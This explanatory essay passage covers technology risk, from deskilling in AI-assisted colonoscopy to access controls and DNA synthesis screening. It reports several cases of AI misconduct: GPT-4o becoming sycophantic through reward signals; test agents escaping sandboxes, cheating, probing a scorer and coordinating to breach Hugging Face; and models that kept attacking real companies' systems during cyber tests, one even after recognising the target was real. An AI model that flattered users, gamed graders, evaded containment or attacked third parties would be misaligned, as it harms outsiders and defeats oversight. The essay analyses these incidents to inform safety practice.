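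The study's own data give another reason for doubt. With AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. However, doctors becoming less attentive could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent was small enough to be chance.

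### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest attempt to check the Polish result found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

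| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But for the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice between those phases, which could have hidden a loss.

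The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may last only while AI is still in use. The Norwegian count also excluded the smallest polyps. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may mostly have missed small growths that the Norwegian count would have left out.

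A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found advanced growths and cancers at significantly higher rates without AI, so the tool may have been distracting them with trivial growths.

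The counts in the hospital team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) make this less worrying. Among 2,356 patients in each group, doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without. The gap looked larger in percentages, apparently because they were shares of all the growths found, and doctors using AI found many more small ones. Doctors still found fewer cancers with AI, 16 compared with 31. But the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed than that doctors had missed growths that large.

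Trainees may respond differently from experienced doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had first trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. An experiment with programmers suggests that AI can instead hinder learning. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found in 2026 that people learning a new software library scored 17 percent lower in some conditions when they used AI, especially if they left most of the work to it. Those programmers were learning a new skill, so the experiment doesn't show that AI erodes skills people already have.

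In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) calls the Polish finding a "signal", his term for a result from a single study or a weak design. That seems right. The later studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely, but none of them repeated the Polish design with a proper comparison group. Budzyń and two colleagues have said they meant the study to generate hypotheses, and they want randomised trials.

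### Whether a lost skill matters

Some skills become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that younger colleagues, who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* (Rosenbluth) quotes the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who thinks AI is different because it needs lasting human supervision. An AI system can get worse as patients and equipment change, and a doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma may not notice the decline.

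For colonoscopy, a rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6 points when it is off, doctors will find more adenomas overall unless it is off in more than 57 percent of examinations:

8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 6.0) = 57 percent

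But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in those trials' control groups had already lost skill by using AI, which would exaggerate the measured benefit of AI. If lost skill accounts for the full 6 points, the real gain is only 2.1 points and the threshold falls to 26 percent. These figures concern adenomas, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

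The average also hides what could happen on a day when the tool fails. If a faulty update disabled it at every hospital at once, as the CrowdStrike update disabled computers, patients would depend on whatever unaided skill their doctors had kept. A hospital that always leaves the AI on would have no record of that skill. The Polish researchers could look for a loss only because the tool was off on some days. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

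## AI systems released or tested in good faith

In April 2025, OpenAI learned within about three days, partly from users' reactions, that it had made ChatGPT worse. Learning whether a hospital's doctors are losing skill can take longer, because it may require months of records.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The update was meant to make the model more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Instead the model became sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Any service this large will have users in distress,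 and such replies could harm them most.

The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several "reward signals", for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

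An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest reply = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply ranks above the honest one once w exceeds 0.4. Suppose three separate changes each move 0.15 of the weight towards approval. Any one or two of them would leave the honest reply first, but all three together raise w to 0.45, which puts the flattering reply first. OpenAI had judged its changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial.

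OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its automated tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, so they were badly suited to finding harm that a well-meant change did to ordinary users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

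The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

Withdrawing the update was easy by comparison. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the old version. Two days of general release had also helped by revealing a problem that a small trial had not.

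But a weekend of feedback reveals only the harms that people notice and report within a weekend. Someone who slowly came to depend on a flattering adviser might never complain. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI also wrote that people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more harm as people bring more serious questions to the model. It is a nuisance when someone is planning a holiday but could be dangerous when they are planning to stop taking medicine.

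OpenAI said it added the feedback signal to make the model more helpful, but the updated model broke OpenAI's own published rules against sycophancy. Judged by that stated aim, this was a revenge effect. If the aim had been higher approval ratings, the update would have been a success, at least in the trial. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, so the size of the effect is unknown.

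### The breach of Hugging Face

The GPT-4o tests did not keep a bad release from reaching users. In July 2026, a test itself harmed a company that had no part in the testing.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But many of the agents found ways to reach the internet and one another, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

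The best account of the agents' behaviour comes from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

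Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents there had already found the right answer by cheating. But they had read a description of ExploitGym online, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was futile, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how answers were obtained.

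The breach also shows how copies of a technology can fail together without a shared fault striking them all at once. The repetition formula applies to independent trials, but on the message board one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others. Of 533 agents active there during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although a few wrote that it was unethical and refused. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. More copies therefore increased the severity of the worst case as well as the chance of some failure.

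OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had used a similar message board during training since 12 May, and one had reached the internet by 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May. On 4 July heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared service, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it, incidentally erasing the board. They did not know what the agents had been doing there, and testing resumed. Agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, but OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage had not grasped what the other team had seen. If so, they restarted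 the tests in good faith, but their care proved inadequate.

The agents also ran without many of the protections that customers' agents have, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, and found that attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

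Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. What OpenAI does report is probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own negligence.

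### One contractor and several AI companies

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude could reach the internet.

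| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of one company's data | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, including a security company's | Considered that it might be real, then decided it was simulated |
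| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, which gives Anthropic some optimism, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from only three cases. The models faced different scenarios and different evidence, so the newest model could easily have done best by chance.

Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a company would have an even chance of at least one failure after roughly 16,000 runs if failures were independent. However, four of the six occurred in the same scenario and struck the same company, so they were not independent. Counting those four as one failure halves the rate to about 1 in 47,000, but the open connection is just as dangerous.

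Other companies had used the same scenario. The contractor, Irregular, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had invented a company as a target without noticing that a real internet address matched the name. Most models attacked the simulated company as instructed, but in a few runs a model went to the real one.

In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had been involved in a similar case. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Google disclosed similar cases in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* says that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, including those of the company with the unlucky name. A Google executive said that the model stopped in all three cases. That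 article and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) link an OpenAI model to the Irregular tests as well. This case was separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own research systems.

This is a small example of common dependence. Four competing companies relied on one contractor, so a single badly chosen name and an open connection caused an incident at each of them. If each company had written its own tests, the name would have affected only one of them, but there would have been four chances to leave a connection open. Sharing a contractor also made the repair quicker, because Irregular disabled the scenario for everyone. It says it told the developers concerned in late July.

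Nobody noticed the incidents for months, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris says she was taken aback by how long the companies took and by the lack of live monitoring. Irregular answers that such cases are hard to find. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and an ordinary alarm for suspicious behaviour would go off constantly in a test that asks models to behave like attackers. That explains why nobody spotted the attacks in the logs, but someone could still have found the open connection by checking before the test whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

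The Irregular cases look like ordinary breakdowns. Anthropic thought a connection was closed when it was open, and closing it would have prevented the harm without changing the purpose of the test. The Hugging Face breach was closer to a revenge effect. OpenAI's sandbox also had flaws, but the pressure to escape came from choices OpenAI made for the test, including very hard tasks, long running times and few safeguards. The result was a cyberattack, the kind of harm the test was meant to help prevent.

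### Whether the knowledge was worth the harm

The known damage was modest. The agents took credentials, copied some private data and perhaps altered one company's systems. OpenAI learned that its agents could organise themselves in large groups, which its safeguards had not allowed for. It also found previously unknown flaws in software that other companies use, and reported at least one to the software's maker. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning when its most capable models use tools in training or tests. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research and OpenAI never planned to release it, but the company expects other models, including freely downloadable ones, to be similarly capable soon.

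Most of this could have been learned without a victim. An OpenAI team had already seen agents pass messages and reach the internet in May, and a better sandbox would have recorded the same escape attempts while blocking them. The Irregular cases revealed even less about what the models can do, since Irregular itself says the real company's security was so weak that most leading models could break in. Anthropic did learn something from these cases about whether its models stop when a target turns out to be real, but it might also have learned that from a convincing imitation of the internet.

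Irregular's best argument for some real internet access is that attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. An underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, which could do far more harm than these breaches did. The argument supports controlled access, with limits on which addresses a model can reach, but not access that the testers do not know about.

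The breach may also have been useful as an early and fairly small accident. In a personal view published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that might be the last. We can only guess whether another will come, but this one led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests.

### Coding assistants

Coding assistants, which write and edit software for programmers, have spread much further than the models in those tests. He et al. (2026) followed 802 developers and found that the amount of work they merged into projects' shared code roughly doubled, while the rate at which changes were reverted, or taken out again, stayed flat. Changes are usually reverted because they caused a problem.

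A flat revert rate is good news, but it means total reverts doubled along with merges. If a developer used to merge 100 changes a month and the team reverted two, the developer now merges 200 and the team reverts four. The project keeps 196 changes instead of 98, so it gains far more than it loses, provided the extra changes are useful and reverts are a fair measure of harm.

The rate at which changes are reverted is only a partial measure of quality. Programmers often fix a fault with another change and leave the first in place, and undiscovered security weaknesses don't affect the rate. Colleagues who review twice as many changes may also examine each less carefully and find fewer faults, so the rate could stay flat even as quality fell. The result is fairly strong evidence against a surge of obvious, immediate failures, but much weaker evidence about faults that take years to appear, or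 about whether the developers could still do the work unaided.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work, downloads did not rise to match. At the 180 percent figure, developers were doing a little over twice as much coding for each release.

That gap does not have to mean waste. Writing code is only one part of making software, alongside deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. Suppose that writing code used to take 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a share of the old, is

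0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

so a team could produce 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3 times, as many releases. This would fit both figures without any loss of effort. The remaining work would simply have moved to the stages that AI had not speeded up.

Other explanations fit equally well. Each release might contain more than before, which would make the 30 percent an underestimate of the benefit. Assistants might make more small edits to reach the same result, so "activity" would overstate how much they achieved. Or developers might be writing features they later abandon, which would be a real loss. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how large the releases were, how long changes waited for review, and how much finished code never reached a user.

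The download figure makes the optimistic explanations less convincing. If the additional software met an important need, more people would probably have downloaded it. However, users have limited time and may take years to find a new program, and improving a program that people already have may add little to its downloads.

Releases rose, so none of this amounts to a reversal. It looks more like Tenner's repeating effect, with extra coding in place of extra housework. The two studies measured different groups, so their results can't be linked into a single chain. But both show why the number of merged changes is a poor measure of benefit to users.

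### What incident counts can show

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, and it is tempting to read a rising count as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. The count depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share recorded

Suppose that use of a technology triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause an incident, and the share of incidents recorded in a database rises from 10 to 20 percent. The number of recorded incidents triples, because 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, but total harm rises by only half if the incidents are equally serious. Without figures for use and recording, nobody could tell this case from one in which the failure rate tripled while use and recording stayed the same.

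The share of incidents that gets recorded varies widely. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country that reports well could therefore look more dangerous than one that hardly reports at all. Incidents also tend to be reported in bursts. The Irregular cases date from April and May onwards, but they became public between July and September, after one disclosure set off a search. A graph by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer, caused more by the search than by the models.

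It is also unclear what to count as one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents, and at least four of its entries cover the Meta breach. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the model modified another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the breach with an unrelated court order for $567 million. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups it with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. AI generated the summaries, and the OECD states that they are not its official views. Irregular regards all of its customers' cases as one underlying issue. Adding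 up the companies' own figures would not give a reliable total either, because several models may have attacked the same company.

Severity is just as hard to compare. A database may record an attack by 700 agents as a single entry. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The GPT-4o update might not count under that definition, although it reached ChatGPT's general user base.

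An incident database can show that a failure mode exists, since one well-documented case is enough. Once duplicates are removed, it also gives a lower bound on the number of incidents, and it can show that apparently separate failures share a supplier. Measuring the failure rate requires records that also include the uses in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic could calculate a rate only because it had kept its test transcripts and searched all 141,006 relevant ones.

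## Governance by limiting access

Incident records describe harm that has already happened. People who favour containment want to act before a technology reaches those who might misuse it, because some harms are irreversible and some technologies can't be recalled.

### The case for control before release

A company that holds back an AI model can still release it later, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run it, it can never get them back. Developers also can't recall a gene drive once it is spreading among wild mosquitoes. If wider access makes harm more likely, and nobody can undo the worst of that harm, the decision about access has to come before release.

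An invented example shows how much this argument depends on irreversibility. Suppose a new tool would bring benefits worth 10 a month for five years, or 600 in all. There is also a 2 percent chance that it has a use so dangerous that releasing it would cause a net loss of 10,000. Immediate release is worth, on average,

0.98 × 600 − 0.02 × 10,000 = 388

Six months of testing would give up 60 of the benefits. If the tests were certain to reveal the danger, and the company then released only a safe tool, waiting would be worth

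0.98 × 540 = 529

so the company should wait. But if it could withdraw the tool at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 200, immediate release would be worth 584, and waiting would be a mistake. Wildavsky's trial and error suits that second situation. The example also assumes that tests find the danger, and no test in 1930 would have found what CFCs do to ozone.

Suleyman wants containment as a middle course. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, he thinks a complete halt to progress is neither feasible nor desirable, but that progress without limits would bring the consequences he fears. His book ends with ten steps, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs list in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* (2024). He would fund safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, audit safety measures, and slow development, perhaps with export controls,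 because "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". Governments would build technology themselves, set standards and negotiate treaties. He also calls on critics to become makers, companies to combine profit with a higher purpose, engineers to accept limits, the public to form movements, and everyone to make the separate measures fit together.

Few of these steps restrict access directly. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman went further, suggesting that the thinking behind export controls against China could also be used to limit who develops the most powerful AI at home. He also wanted to ban AI from some settings altogether, such as election campaigns. His example of successful containment was the "extremely strict licensing regime" that keeps aircraft safe. But passenger numbers grew about sevenfold while that regime was making flying safer. Aviation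 licences control who may build and fly airliners, but billions of people still travel in them. Containment, as Suleyman uses the word, therefore covers both keeping a technology from most people and letting it spread under strict rules, and aviation is evidence only for the second policy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for the first policy, but only for the most dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They borrow the idea of non-proliferation from nuclear policy. States with a dangerous capability try to keep it from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI as an expert hacker or virologist. They propose keeping track of advanced AI chips (compute security), protecting model weights from theft (information security), and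 making the models themselves hard to misuse (AI security). They see this as a way to give societies time to become more resilient.

### Controlling scarce inputs

Nuclear weapons have not spread widely, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Governments can require export licences, inspect the sites where chips are supposed to be, and ask manufacturers to build in features that reveal a chip's location.

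Chips differ from uranium in one important respect. A bomb needs about as much fissile material as it did decades ago, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes N chips today, that the number halves every h years, and that a hostile group can obtain n chips. The group can train the model after

h × log₂(N ÷ n) years

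If the requirement N is 10,000 chips, its halving time h is one year and the group has 1,000 chips, the group needs to wait 3.3 years. Controls that cut its supply to 100 chips would double the wait to 6.6 years but would not stop it. Every tenfold cut adds 3.3 years, or half that if the requirement halves every six months.

Chip controls also do little against a group that already has a model's weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The controls therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, chip controls can slow the development of later models but not the use of that one.

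### DNA synthesis as a worked case

Screening works where users must buy something from a supplier. When a DNA company's software flags an order, the company checks the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill it. Gammack describes this process from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

Companies began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically in 2002 and that private organisations had written screening software by the middle of that decade. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a supplier that skips screening may win business from those that screen, because screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing one. Gammack, whose own company screens,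 would benefit from a law that made his competitors screen too, but that doesn't make his description of the incentive wrong.

The United States first attached screening to public money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, explains that the framework of April 2024 made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal life-science funding. The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026 with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules:

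- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
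- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to. A future president can also change the policy, because it is not a law. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close the main gap by directing the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and in mid-November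 NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result.

The European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law by January 2026, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Such proposals are not binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them. Britain published guidance in 2024 but had no legal requirement in August 2026, when ministers were considering one. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that one option was to amend existing law, and notes that British rules will have limited effect unless other centres of gene synthesis adopt similar ones. American rules may have a wider effect, because foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to American customers even without a treaty, as Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening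 at an inflection point*.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the American policy but saw several ways around it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older benchtop machines remain in use, since the policy only encourages makers to buy them back, and that scientists can modify a microbe without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

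Incomplete coverage matters more than it may seem, because an attacker can try again. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As an illustration, suppose that exactly 80 percent screen, and that nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order. Then 72 percent of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who tried five suppliers at random would have a high chance of finding at least one that didn't:

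1 − 0.72^5 = 81 percent

If the first supplier to catch the order reported it and the police acted immediately, the attacker would in effect have one attempt, with a 28 percent chance of success. Reporting would therefore help more here than a modest improvement in the software. The group also aims to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through, because an attacker who knew would need only one attempt.

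The software needs constant maintenance too. In the 2025 study, it missed AI-altered proteins until the screening companies repaired it. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody must pay for every later repair and must also check that suppliers install it.

### Staged release and restricted versions

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can control access to it without controlling any physical input. In a staged release, the company gives a small group access, looks for problems and then admits more users. It can also offer restricted versions, which let different users use different abilities of the model for as long as the company thinks necessary.

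In September 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra by releasing it in stages and restricting what most users could do with it. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale of danger. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions. OpenAI said it planned to relax the restrictions for more users through its Daybreak programme.

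Under this arrangement, everyone can use the model, but most people can't use one dangerous function, so a programmer loses little. It also gives defenders a chance to find flaws first. If they alone have the better tool, they can repair many of them before attackers catch up.

Limiting access can fail in several ways. OpenAI must recognise a forbidden request even when someone disguises it as ordinary work, and a trusted tester may turn out to be careless or dishonest. Theft of the weights would remove every restriction. Limits on customers also don't prevent accidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test that involved no customers. Containment therefore has to cover testing as well as release, and testing may be the riskier stage for Astra's cyber functions.

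### How much time a limit buys

Restricting access to one company's model becomes much less effective once someone publishes a comparable one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If that gap applied to Astra, an open model could match its cyber functions between January and April 2027.

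Both estimates could be wrong in either direction for a particular danger. An open model may do well on test questions because its developers trained it on similar ones, and then do worse in practice, which would make the real gap longer. Attacking a test system is also usually easier than attacking a network whose owners are watching. But a group with a narrow purpose can adapt an open model to that purpose and reach a dangerous level before the average open model does. The restrictions may also change the gap. Developers sometimes train open models on the answers of closed models, which they can't do with functions OpenAI keeps to itself.

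Four months is a short time for an institution. Two months was not enough for many organisations to install the patch that could have protected them from WannaCry. A four-month delay can still be valuable if people use it to find and fix the most serious flaws, but otherwise it only postpones the harm. Suppose open access to some ability would cause 20 serious attacks a month until defences improved. The delay would prevent 80 attacks if defences improved on the same date with or without it, but none if defenders began work only after the first attacks.

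Delays may last much longer in biology, where an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information. If a supplier refuses an order for DNA, a newer open model can't provide it. This is a good reason to put the strictest controls on synthesis, even when information about biology is already widespread.

### Power, surveillance and lost benefits

Limits on access give power to whoever decides the exceptions. OpenAI chooses which security researchers may use Astra's full cyber functions, so it can favour some defenders over others, and everyone outside the chosen group must trust OpenAI's judgement. Governments could abuse the same power more seriously. Worley notes in his Air University review that Suleyman himself warns of deep surveillance states and of corporations as dominant as the East India Company once was. Strict containment could help create either. Khooshabeh and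 Underwood object that Suleyman relies on the nation-state for aims that conflict with state power.

The usual reply is that unrestricted access also gives power to dangerous people, and that a government can divide the power to restrict access. NTI proposes that the Commerce Department write the DNA rules while NIST tests the screening software. Private suppliers would still make the sales, so no single body would control the whole process. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which the industry gains too much influence over its regulator. That risk is real here because the companies themselves are asking for the rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Their support is weaker evidence that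 the rules are fair than that they are workable, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors can.

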